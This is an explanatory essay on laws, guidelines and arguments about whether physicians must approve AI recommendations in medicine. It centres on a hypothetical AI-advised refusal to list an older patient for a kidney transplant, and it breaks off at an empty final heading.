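# Physician oversight of AI medical decisions, and the case of refusing transplants to older patients

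## Where do algorithms and physicians each decide?

Hospitals use software to estimate risks, read scans and rank patients for treatment. Many guidelines and some laws permit this only if a physician makes the final decision about each patient, a requirement usually called physician or human oversight. Organ transplantation is a difficult case for this requirement because donated organs are scarce, scores already help to rank the people who need them, and a patient's age affects who gets a transplant.

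In a hypothetical case, a 72-year-old woman with kidney failure has spent a year on dialysis. Her kidney specialist sends her to a transplant hospital, where a model predicts how long she would survive after a transplant. The prediction falls below a cut-off that the hospital has chosen, and the screen shows a recommendation against putting her on the waiting list. A transplant physician reads the recommendation and signs the refusal.

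The model in this case is clinical decision support, software that gives a clinician a prediction, classification or recommendation about a patient. It cannot refuse anyone by itself, because a physician must sign each decision. This arrangement has a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each AI recommendation before it takes effect. If the software instead sent out refusals, and a physician monitored them on a dashboard and could step in when a case looked odd, the hospital would have a human on the loop.

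Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, base the choice between these arrangements on risk. They accept a human on the loop for low-risk work, such as processing reports of non-serious side effects in a clinical trial, where software handles most reports and flags the difficult ones. For medium and high risks they want a human in the loop, such as a researcher who checks the software's choice of trial participants against each patient's medical history. They also call people who keep ultimate authority over a system "human in command". Their clinical example is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects a safety prediction, which is hard to distinguish from a human in the loop. The term is more useful if it refers to the people who decide what a system is for. In the hypothetical hospital, those are the managers and doctors who bought the model and set the cut-off.

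The physician could have listed the patient anyway, which would have been an override, a clinician's decision to depart from the system's recommendation. Or she might have examined the patient, found a sound heart and good mobility, and still signed the refusal because the software had advised it. That would be automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation over other evidence or one's own judgment. Measuring how often this happens takes experiments, because the signed form looks the same when a physician has weighed everything and agrees with the model. Kandikatla and Radeljić also cite other researchers' warning that people in the loop can end up in a "moral crumple zone", where they take the blame for failures that began in an opaque system.

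### The four steps to a transplant

The doctor treating a patient's kidney disease decides whether to refer her to a transplant hospital for evaluation, so she can be turned away before any transplant physician sees her file. The international *KDIGO Clinical Practice Guideline on the Evaluation and Management of Candidates* (Chadban, Ahn and colleagues, 2020) recommends that doctors consider patients with severe chronic kidney disease for a transplant if kidney failure is likely, and refer them 6 to 12 months before dialysis is due to begin. Its list of conditions that should prevent referral for a kidney transplant alone includes severe irreversible lung disease, heart disease that a cardiologist thinks rules out the operation, and progressive neurodegenerative disease, but not age. A doctor who decides against referral should record the reasons and tell the patient.

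At this point, software such as iChoose Kidney can estimate a patient's risk of dying on dialysis and after a transplant, so that she and her doctor can compare and discuss the two. If the doctor does not refer her, no transplant hospital evaluates her, which makes this the least visible kind of refusal.

The transplant hospital decides whether to list a patient, and this is the decision the hypothetical physician signed. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) is the public-private partnership that connects US transplant hospitals and sets policy for them. OPTN tells patients in *Frequently Asked Questions about Multiple Listing and Waiting Time Transfer* (2026) that each hospital uses its own criteria for accepting a candidate. A survival model or a frailty score may inform the decision. Chadban and colleagues recommend that a team make it, with at least a transplant physician,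 a transplant surgeon and a professional experienced in the psychosocial aspects of transplantation. One physician signing a model's recommendation would not meet that guidance, even if the prediction were accurate.

Two of the guideline's recommendations are hard to apply together in the case of the 72-year-old. Chadban and colleagues recommend approving patients whose estimated survival is acceptable by national standards, which gives hospitals a reason to use a survival model. They also recommend against excluding anyone because of age alone, and say age should be considered in the context of other illnesses and frailty. They grade the recommendation against exclusion 1A, meaning it is strong and based on high-quality evidence. A model that based its prediction mostly on age could make a refusal because of age look like a refusal because of poor expected survival, and a physician who saw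 only the final number couldn't tell the difference. For psychosocial questionnaires, the guideline explicitly suggests that teams not use them in isolation to determine candidacy, though the evidence for this is weak.

A refusal to list shuts the patient out of the later steps. The nonprofit United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS) built the US matching software, and its explainer *Is it really a list?* compares the waiting list to a pool. The software searches that pool each time an organ becomes available, and a patient whom no hospital has listed is not in it. She remains on dialysis, but she can seek a second opinion, and under the KDIGO guideline hospitals should tell her so. She can also ask another hospital to evaluate her, though her insurance may not cover the cost. The one protection US kidney patients have against delay is that their waiting time runs from the start of dialysis.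 A patient who is listed a year late keeps credit for that year but does not get back the offers she might have received during it.

After a refusal, the hospital also cannot find out whether the prediction that kept the patient off the list was wrong, because nobody can observe how long she would have lived with a transplant.

Patients already on the waitlist can also lose access to transplants. A hospital may make a patient inactive when she is ill or when it needs more information. Patients cannot receive a transplant while inactive, according to SRTR, the US Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients. OPTN's *Require Patient Notification for Waitlist Status Changes* proposed that hospitals notify patients of a change in status within 10 business days. At the time, OPTN policy did not require hospitals to tell patients about these changes.

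The next step is allocation, the ranking of listed patients for a particular donated organ. No physician decides about an individual patient at this step. For each organ, the US software applies OPTN policy to facts such as blood type, immune characteristics, organ size, medical urgency and waiting time, and produces a new ordered list called a "match run". The list can include thousands of candidates, according to LifeSource's *Organ allocation* (2025), a guide from one of the organ procurement organisations that arrange donation. Staff at these organisations then send out offers in that order.

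Human judgment enters allocation earlier, when volunteer committees of transplant professionals, patients, donor families and members of the public write the policy. OPTN can then monitor the results and change the rules. This is closer to a human on the loop than a human in the loop, because OPTN monitors the policy as a whole. No one refuses a patient near the bottom of the match run, but other people get offers first.

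Clinicians decide again at offer acceptance, when the transplant team accepts or declines an organ for its patient. The team reviews the donor's record, the patient's condition and the logistics, and may have software that predicts how the patient would do with that organ. According to UNOS, the organ goes to another patient if the team doesn't accept it within one hour. UNOS and LifeSource both say the team makes the choice on the patient's behalf, but SRTR tells patients that when the call comes, they will have to decide quickly whether to accept the organ or stay on the list. Both accounts can be true, but patients can only consider offers that their team presents to them.

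When a physician declines an organ, the patient stays on the waiting list. Waiting for a better match is sometimes sensible, but MIT (2025) cites earlier research in *JAMA Cardiology* in which candidates at transplant centres with lower acceptance rates were more likely to die. The same article describes a study by Hammaad Adam and other researchers from MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital, who analysed records of more than 160,000 transplant candidates from 2010 to 2020. The odds that physicians would accept a liver offer were 7 per cent lower for Black patients than for white patients, and the odds for a lung offer were 20 per cent lower. Adam cautioned that clinical conditions missing from the analysis could account for some of the gap. The figures therefore do not prove that physicians were biased, but they do show that unequal outcomes can arise at a step where a physician has the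 final say.

A surgeon who disagrees with the ranking from a match run can decline an organ for her own patient, but the process UNOS describes includes no step for her to move that patient up.

### Formulas, fitted models and machine learning

This pathway involves quite different kinds of algorithms. The simplest is a published formula that combines a few measurements. Examples are MELD, which is used to score the severity of liver disease in the United States and the Eurotransplant region (a group of European countries that share organs), and its British counterpart, UKELD. Hospitals compute both mainly from blood tests, and anyone with the test results can check the calculation.

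To fit a statistical model to registry data, analysts choose a target variable, the outcome the model will predict, and then use past patients' records to estimate how much each characteristic contributed to that outcome. These estimates become the model's weights. Two such models are Estimated Post-Transplant Survival (EPTS), which ranks US kidney candidates by expected survival after a transplant, and the UK's Transplant Benefit Score (TBS), which ranks liver patients by predicted survival over five years with a transplant minus predicted survival over the same period without one. These models overlap with published formulas because an agency can publish the weights once analysts have estimated them, as OPTN does for EPTS.

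Machine-learning models also learn from records, but they can combine many inputs in ways that a physician can't read as a short list of weights. Language models, which learn from large amounts of text, can take in a patient's file as prose and reply in prose. UHN's *AI for Transplant Decision-Making* describes an experiment at University Health Network, a hospital group in Toronto, in which researchers simulated a liver transplant selection committee with several language-model "agents", each with its own clinical role. They tested it on 20 years of data from more than 8,000 adult liver transplants, according to York University, where the co-senior author Divya Sharma works. Sharma argued that the approach was worth trying because unconscious bias can affect the deliberations of human committees. The system made no decisions about patients awaiting treatment.

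If the hypothetical hospital replaced its model with a one-line formula, little would change for the 72-year-old. Someone would still have chosen what to predict and where to put the cut-off. The physician could defer to the formula as readily as to a neural network, and the patient would still be off the list. Many people would not call such a formula AI, since they reserve the term for machine learning and language models, and computer-based organ matching dates from 1977.

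The history of US kidney allocation supports treating fixed rules and machine learning systems together. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, draws lessons from it for any AI-based system that makes decisions affecting human lives. One dispute was over the fixed, state-based boundaries used to allocate kidneys. Even without machine learning, these boundaries affected how long people waited, and waiting times could differ by a factor of 20 between territories. Wealthy patients could improve their chances by joining lists at several centres. UNOS eventually replaced the boundaries with a radius around each donor hospital.

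Some types of algorithm are easier to inspect than others. With a published formula, a physician can see whether age counts and by how much, but she still has to judge whether the formula suits her patient.

### Has an AI system refused transplants to older patients?

As of October 2026, there appears to be no documented case of an AI system refusing transplants to older patients. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because US hospitals set their own criteria for adding patients to the transplant waiting list, and a refusal inside one hospital may not leave a public record.

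Jang's *When Faulty AI Falls Into the Wrong Hands* examines a lawsuit that accuses the US insurer UnitedHealthcare of using an erroneous AI model to deny coverage for elderly patients' care. This is the closest allegation to the transplant case, but it concerns payment for care, and the lawsuit alone does not establish that it is true.

ETV Bharat's *Who Gets The Kidney?* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers led by Hadi Hosseini at Penn State asked several chatbots to choose which of two imaginary patients should receive the only kidney. The patients were described by details such as age, number of dependents, health and drinking habits. The chatbots tended to focus narrowly on a single factor, such as drinking, and almost never expressed indecision, while people given such choices in earlier studies often expressed it. Hosseini said the team did not mean to encourage the use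 of AI in place of professional judgment.

The review *Artificial intelligence and transplanting the elderly* found that AI studies had not focused specifically on older recipients, and that most machine-learning models treated age as a continuous variable. In such a model, each additional year can shift the prediction without any explicit rule, such as "nobody over 70", that a patient could point to. People sometimes act as if there were a cutoff at 70. University of Michigan's *Bias against older organ donors may be leading to smaller organ supply* describes a study in which procurement organisations and transplant centres were about 5 per cent less likely to choose organs from donors aged 70 than from donors aged 69. That study concerned the age of donors, so it is not direct evidence about older people who need an organ.

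The best documented case of age bias in a transplant algorithm disadvantaged younger patients rather than older ones. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues describe a national scheme, used since 2018, under which some younger patients seemed unable to get a liver however ill they became.

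## Which guidelines and laws require a physician's final decision?

Most rules on AI in medicine mention oversight or judgment, but they require different things. A duty to decide requires a qualified person, rather than software, to make the decision. A duty to review requires a person to examine the software's output before it takes effect. A duty to preserve the ability to judge requires the organisations that build or use the software to leave clinicians able to disagree with it. A hospital could meet this last duty even if the physician who refused the 72-year-old woman a transplant never used her own judgment, as long as the physician was free to do so.

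The clearest requirements that a physician make the final decision apply to insurers that refuse to pay for care. The rules for hospitals are looser, and none of the main ones deals specifically with a transplant hospital's decision to put a patient on the waiting list.

### Guidance from the WHO and the AMA

The World Health Organization (WHO) set out six principles in its 2021 guidance, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health*. The first is to protect human autonomy, meaning that people should remain in control of health systems and medical decisions. This is close to a duty to decide, but the guidance is not binding, and it leaves open how closely a person must be involved in each case to count as being in control. It also proposes a "human warranty", under which patients and clinicians help evaluate a system, and people supervise it at chosen points before and after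 it goes into use.

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US physicians, adopted firmer policies at its annual meeting in June 2026, under which AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. Its delegates also opposed replacing a physician's review of insurance coverage decisions with autonomous or semi-autonomous systems. The policies commit the AMA to campaign for such rules but don't bind insurers or hospitals.

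Two later AMA documents are less categorical. The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (August 2026) lists clinical judgment among five lasting responsibilities of the profession. Under it, physicians remain responsible for decisions that reflect each patient's circumstances, preferences and goals, but they are also expected to help work out which responsibilities should stay with physicians and which technology, patients or other staff can safely support.

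In October the AMA released a framework for agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Kallur reports in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that its central principle is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". The framework has four parts. First, a healthcare provider should identify the clinical function the system performs. Second, the provider should examine the evidence that the system can perform that function and the consequences if it fails. Third, the provider should define what the system may do and under what oversight. Fourth, the provider should assign accountability according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm.

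For the hypothetical survival model, the second part would mean checking whether its predictions hold for patients in their seventies. The review would need to be rigorous because a wrong refusal could shorten a patient's life by years. The third part is harder to reconcile with the June policies. Kallur describes the required oversight as "human or institutional", and the framework, which is also not binding, allows both authority and oversight to change as evidence accumulates. A system with a strong enough record could therefore end up with a human on the loop, or with only a committee that periodically checks its results.

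Guidance from state medical boards could have more force, because the boards license and can discipline physicians. According to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care Could Shape Public* (2026), the Federation of State Medical Boards convened a workgroup in early October 2026 to start on recommendations for overseeing clinical AI. For now, these recommendations would also be voluntary.

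### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but its oversight duties cover only the systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers (the companies or public bodies that develop a system) to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. It does not require these people to be physicians.

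Both articles preserve people's ability to judge, but neither requires a hospital to have someone approve each output. The Act does require approval of that kind when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The deployer generally may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers did not extend this requirement to decisions about medical treatment. The EU's data protection law also restricts decisions that software makes alone.

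Companies that break these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides how far fines apply to its own public bodies, which matters in countries where the state runs most hospitals.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are regulated products or parts of them. A system already in service before the date that applies to it is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, but public authorities must eventually make their existing systems comply.

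### Is an organ allocation score a high-risk system?

The Act's list of high-risk uses does not mention organ allocation, so the answer depends on how a score works, who runs it and what they use it for.

A score first has to count as an AI system. The Act defines one as a system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations, and its preamble excludes software that only executes rules written by people. Software that calculates MELD is probably excluded, while a machine-learning model that predicts survival is clearly an AI system. Statistical models fitted to registry data are harder to classify, because the fitting involves learning from data but the resulting software only does arithmetic.

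An AI system can become high-risk through EU product law. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is usually a medical device that needs approval from an outside assessor, and AI in such a device is high-risk. This probably covers a survival model that a company sells to transplant hospitals. A hospital that builds a model for its own use can often avoid the outside assessment under an exemption for in-house devices, in which case this route may not apply.

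A system can also be high-risk because its use is on the list of high-risk uses. The list includes systems that public authorities, or bodies acting for them, use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public services, including healthcare. It also includes systems for triaging emergency patients. A model that helps a public hospital decide whether to put a patient on the transplant waiting list fits the first description fairly well. An allocation score fits less well, because everyone it ranks is already on the waiting list. For the score to fit, a court or regulator would have to accept that a patient who is always ranked last has in effect been found ineligible. The model used in refusing to list a patient is therefore more likely to be high-risk than the score that ranks patients afterwards.

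The UK has left the EU, so the Act would not ordinarily apply to British transplant scores.

### The FDA's conditions for decision support software

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a device, so the maker may need the agency's permission to sell it. Congress exempted some clinical decision support by statute in 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a nonbinding guidance document issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the exemption.

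To be exempt, software must meet four conditions:

- It must not analyse medical images, or signals such as the trace from a heart monitor.
- It must work with medical information, such as a patient's records or published clinical guidelines.
- It must support or provide recommendations to a health professional, and not replace or direct her judgment.
- Its purpose must include enabling the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

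The fourth condition resembles a duty to review, but it applies to the product, so a physician who ignores the information the product provides breaks no FDA rule. The FDA recommends that makers identify the software's inputs, describe in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm, and say which patients the data came from. The software should also flag missing or unexpected data about the patient being assessed.

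The FDA gives kidney failure as one of its examples. Software can be exempt if it lists treatment options by matching a patient's records to practice guidelines, names those guidelines, shows how she meets their criteria, and leaves the physician time to study them. The hypothetical hospital's model instead produces a single recommendation against listing, and the FDA treats a specific treatment directive as failing the third condition. The agency says it will not enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. But for a 72-year-old with a sound heart and good mobility, both a transplant and continued dialysis might be appropriate.

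Another example is software that estimates the risk of death or complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against it, provided that it uses clinical characteristics and published evidence, it supports planning and shared decision-making, and a health professional reviews the output. If the same software also analysed medical images or genomic data without an accepted role in such predictions, the FDA would regulate it. Giving a patient and her physician a risk estimate to discuss is also quite different from using a cut-off to refuse her a transplant.

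The exemption doesn't cover urgent decisions, because the FDA considers that a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency still has not said when a decision counts as time-critical. The decision to accept an organ might count, since a US transplant team has an hour to make it. Software that predicts how a patient would do with that organ might therefore need regulation as a device, while software that makes a similar prediction months earlier, when the patient joins the waiting list, might not.

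### California's AB 1979

California has gone further than most states in regulating hospitals and clinics directly. Its Assembly Bill 1979, sponsored by the California Nurses Association, changed a great deal before it became law on 30 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026) describes a March version of the bill that would have banned health facilities from using AI for any activity requiring a licensed professional's judgment. Read literally, that would have ruled out most clinical decision support. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) shows that by 9 April the ban covered only tasks in which AI would replace that judgment.

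The 23 April version of the bill allowed decision support but imposed strict duties on its users. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) for May, facilities would have had to ensure that no clinical decision was based solely on the software's output, and that a licensed professional exercised independent judgment when "reviewing and approving" a decision based on that output. These requirements combined a duty to review with something close to a duty to decide. The California Hospital Association opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it. In May, Farouk (2026) set out the association's position in *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, arguing that AI tools assist clinicians and free up their time.

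Lawmakers then softened the bill in stages, as its successive summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) show. They first replaced "exercises" independent judgment with "retains the ability to exercise" it. By July they had removed the ban on decisions based solely on the output and the words about reviewing and approving, and the bill required facilities to take only "reasonable steps". The enacted law requires health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices to take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed professional retains the ability to exercise independent judgment whenever decision support informs a patient's care.

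The April text of AB 1979 would have put a Californian hospital in breach if its physician refused the 72-year-old a transplant only because of the model's advice. The hospital can probably comply with the enacted text if the physician had the time, information and authority to disagree, whether or not she used them. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a law firm's summary of the legislation, puts AB 1979 under a heading saying that the clinician makes the final call, which describes the April text better than the enacted one.

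The law's one firm limit is that a facility may not use AI to independently perform any clinical function legally reserved for a licensed professional. A hospital that let software refuse patients with no physician involved would very likely break this rule. The state's medical boards have jurisdiction over violations by physicians, and licensing boards can seek court orders when a violation amounts to unlicensed practice. Tools for documentation and routine messages are exempt if they involve no professional judgment.

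Holland & Knight also report that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a related bill, AB 2575, which would have protected health workers from retaliation for following or overriding decision support. He considered its "solely based on" standard of evidence impractical and doubted that the state labour commissioner had the expertise to judge clinical standards. Without that bill, physicians depend more on AB 1979 for protection. A hospital that punished physicians for overriding its model would have trouble showing that it had taken reasonable steps to preserve their judgment, but the law does not give those physicians their own complaint procedure.

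### Insurers and therapists

California's SB 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, has the clearest requirement that a clinician make the decision. Software used by state-regulated health plans and insurers may not deny, delay or change care as medically unnecessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide that care is unnecessary, and they must first consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. Software can still approve requests. State regulators can penalise insurers, and a wilful violation by a health plan is a crime.

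Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect on 1 July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each case individually before the insurer denies a claim or a request for advance approval as medically unnecessary. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source, including an AI model or a colleague. KFF counts eight states that passed laws in 2026 limiting insurers' ability to rely solely on AI or automated systems when they deny or reduce coverage.

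These laws can affect access to transplants because a patient may need her insurer's approval for an evaluation or an operation. If a state-regulated plan in California refused to pay for the 72-year-old's evaluation on the grounds that it was unnecessary, a qualified person would have to make that decision. If the hospital refused to list her, it would only have to let the physician disagree with the model. That protection is weaker, although the refusal may be more serious. At her age, however, she probably has Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, and state rules mostly do not apply to the private plans that provide it. Federal regulations require a physician or other appropriate professional to review a case before one of those plans refuses care as medically unnecessary.

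A narrower Illinois law, HB 1806, has been in force since August 2025 and bars companies from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative and supporting work, but it may not make therapeutic decisions on its own or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. A therapist must review and approve any treatment plan it generates. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation. The act does not directly apply to transplants, but it shows that lawmakers can write a duty to review and approve into law, as California's lawmakers did in April before removing it.

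| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it requires | Enforcement | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO guidance | Nobody | People stay in control of medical decisions | None | 2021 |
| AMA policies and frameworks | Nobody outside the AMA | AI assists physicians; its authority depends on evidence | None | June to October 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI | Preserve the ability to judge | Fines | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
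| FDA guidance | Nobody, but it interprets a binding statute on software | Exempt software lets clinicians review the basis of its advice | FDA can enforce device rules on software that is not exempt | 29 January 2026 |
| California AB 1979 | Health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices | Preserve the ability to judge; no AI performing licensed functions alone | Licensing boards and court orders | 1 January 2027 |
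| California SB 1120 | State-regulated health plans and insurers | A qualified person decides on medical necessity | Penalties; wilful violation by a health plan is a crime | 1 January 2025 |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Health insurers and their medical directors | The medical director reviews each denial | State insurance regulator | 1 July 2026 |
| Illinois HB 1806 | Therapists and companies offering therapy | A therapist reviews and approves AI treatment plans | Fines up to $10,000 per violation | August 2025 |

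### Where AI may act without a physician

Software that fails the FDA's conditions can still be legal, but its maker may have to show the agency that it is safe and effective. The FDA can then authorise it to work without a clinician's interpretation. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a screening result by itself. The task was narrow, and a patient with a positive result then sees an eye specialist, whereas a patient who is refused a place on a transplant list gets a second assessment only if she seeks one.

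Utah is testing a broader exception. Under an agreement with the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that became public in January 2026, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for common long-term medicines. The plan called for physicians to check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the software could renew on its own. It excluded controlled substances. Henry (2026) notes in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, responded to the program, then still a pilot, in a newspaper article after the June meeting. He argued that patients must be able to trust that such systems are subject to meaningful oversight. Utah's agreement covers renewals of medicines that a clinician has already prescribed, so it does not set a precedent for letting software make a first decision about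 treatment.

A federal bill, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238), would go further by allowing an AI system to qualify as a prescriber if the FDA had authorised it and the state permitted it. The bill, introduced in January 2025, has not become law and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in January 2027. An AMA resolution submitted in 2026 cited both the bill and the Utah pilot.

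The Trump administration has also proposed looser and more uniform rules. On 13 November 2026 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, published a plan for what the administration calls clinical super intelligence. CMS suggests that AI could provide parts of Medicare's annual wellness visits, according to National Law Review's *CMS Releases Expansive Clinical Super Intelligence Roadmap* (2026). The agency wants a national standard to replace separate state rules, and a new route to FDA approval that might override state requirements. CMS would begin with low-risk uses and says that AI will not replace the doctor-patient relationship.

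The plan is not binding, so it changes no existing duty. The administration has urged Congress to pass a national standard, which could preempt laws such as AB 1979. KFF considers broad preemption less likely now that Democrats are due to take control of Congress in January.

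## Why should a physician have the last word?

People defend the physician's final say with several arguments, but some of these require only that people set the rules, hear appeals or audit results. *Humans in the Loop*, a law review article by Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), lists jobs that a person in the loop might do, such as correcting errors, taking over when a system fails, giving reasons for a decision and protecting the dignity of the person affected. Crootof and colleagues want policymakers to choose among these jobs and regulate the person and the machine together, instead of carelessly adding a person.

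### Catching errors

A physician may notice when software is wrong. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) tested AI advice with nine primary care physicians. In one case, the AI recommended starting a thyroid medicine before further tests had confirmed that the patient needed it, and the physician rejected the recommendation.

Physicians' ability to recognise an AI's mistakes may fade with disuse. Gitau (2026) warns in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* that pathologists who leave routine slides to software that classifies bone marrow cells may lose the skill they need to spot its errors. Hospitals can counter this by keeping their staff in practice.

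A physician can also reject good advice, and this matters more as models improve. Suppose a model is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. A physician who reverses half of the wrong recommendations and 5 per cent of the right ones removes 50 errors and adds 45, so her review helps slightly. If a better model is wrong in only 10 cases and she reverses recommendations at the same rates, she removes 5 errors and adds about 50.

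The error argument therefore supports having a physician approve every case only if she is right often enough when she disagrees with the model. It supports auditing either way. If a model underestimated the survival of fit people in their seventies, a physician who saw a few of them each year might never notice, but an auditor comparing hundreds of predictions with results could.

### Could a mandatory final say cost lives?

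The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors defended the opposing position in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (JAMA, August 2026). They argue that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They also argue that once AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is better than the two together. If they are right, a law requiring a physician's approval for these tasks will harm some patients and may kill some.

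The evidence against giving physicians the last word includes a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, summarised in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). When AI alone did better than people alone, adding a person reduced performance. One explanation is algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust and override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate. This tendency is strongest among highly trained experts.

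On some complex medical reasoning tasks, AI alone has outperformed people who had access to the same AI. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (BMJ Digital Health & AI, 2026) contrasts these results with what it calls the fundamental theorem of informatics, that a person and a computer together outperform either alone. It also notes that the studies don't reflect the breadth of clinical practice, and that many participants had never used an advanced generative system. Physicians with more training might do better. The article leaves it to future studies to determine whether physicians should be retrained, redirected to other work or replaced, and calls for trials in live clinical settings.

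Critics of the JAMA essay make a similar point about evidence. Southwick (2026) reports in *Ezekiel Emanuel* that the cardiologist Eric Topol said the essay's claim "remains unproven" because the studies were not based on real-world medicine. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, adds that improving a measurable step in care does not always help patients. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, where AI improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not affect the rate of treatment failure. Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations, and say that rules on liability and payment discourage the trials that would settle the matter. Two of them have financial interests in medical AI, while the AMA, on the other side, represents physicians, whose work is at stake.

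The essay's argument is weaker for transplant listing than for diagnosis. None of its five tasks involves deciding who should have access to a scarce organ. A later test can often show whether a diagnosis was right, but not whether it was right to refuse a patient a transplant. A hospital could check its model's predictions for the patients it did list, but they were probably healthier than those it refused.

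A wrong refusal removes the 72-year-old from every later step at that hospital. If the hospital wrongly lists her, the transplant team can still reconsider before she receives an organ, though if it doesn't, someone else may lose that organ. This difference is a reason to let software recommend listing with little review but require a physician to approve each refusal. California's SB 1120 already treats insurers' software this way.

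### Facts missing from the model

A physician may also have information about a patient that the model lacks. In *It's still 100% on me* (2026), a study of physicians and a drug recommendation tool, one participant gave the example of a patient with early dementia who wasn't remembering to take a medicine three times a day. A drug that requires three daily doses could be a poor choice for that patient, even if it works for most others.

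Someone has to meet the patient and notice what matters, even if developers respond to a missing fact by adding it to the model's inputs. Language models can now take in a whole medical file, but the file contains only what someone has thought to ask and write down.

The 72-year-old has a sound heart and good mobility. If the model already uses her heart tests, a physician who overrides it because of her heart is counting the same evidence twice. If the model uses only her age, diagnosis and time on dialysis, her fitness is new evidence and could justify an override. The physician can't tell which is the case unless the hospital provides a list of the model's inputs.

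This argument supports assessing each patient individually before refusing them a transplant. A nurse or physiotherapist could do part of the assessment, but someone with medical training has to judge what the findings mean for surgery.

### Predictions and values

Even a perfect prediction of survival would not show how many years are enough to justify a transplant or how the patient feels about the risks. One 72-year-old might accept a dangerous operation for a chance to stop dialysis, while another might prefer the treatment she knows. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) argues that a model can estimate a health outcome but cannot settle what it will mean to become the person who lives with it.

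This does not show that the physician should choose, because she may substitute her own values for the patient's, and another physician might choose differently for the same person. Ji criticises human oversight for centring on the professional and neglecting the person the decision affects. Lennerz (2026), in *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents*, proposes structured profiles of patients' preferences, which could put the patient's values into the system directly.

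A profile works best for someone who already knows what she wants. Many patients only work this out while discussing the choice, which is why *Medicine Beyond Machines* recommends combining AI advice with shared decision-making in ethically sensitive cases. That supports having a conversation with each patient and a physician who will act on what the patient says.

The cut-off is different because it affects everyone who might need the same organs. If each physician moved it for her own patients, those with lenient physicians would gain at the expense of the rest. Here the argument from values supports having people set the cut-off openly and revise it, which is the job of the humans in command.

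### Someone to consult

Some patients want a person to talk to. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one patient wanted AI to remain a tool so that there would always be a doctor "who explains things to you". According to an opinion piece in Medical Brief, clinicians are still essential for discussing uncertain outcomes and obtaining consent.

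But explaining a decision is different from making it, and a specialist nurse could explain a refusal well. The need for consent is a weak argument too, because consent protects patients from treatment they don't want, and the hospital doesn't need the 72-year-old's consent to withhold a treatment she does want.

The best reply comes from administrative law. A review on the legal site Jotwell cites *Morgan v. United States*, a US Supreme Court case, for the principle that "the one who hears must be the one who decides". If the 72-year-old talks only to someone who can't change the outcome, she has no chance to persuade anyone who can. She needs a hearing with someone who can reverse the refusal, and a prompt appeal could provide that just as well as a meeting before the decision. Patients whom the hospital agrees to list don't need a hearing.

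### Someone to hold to account

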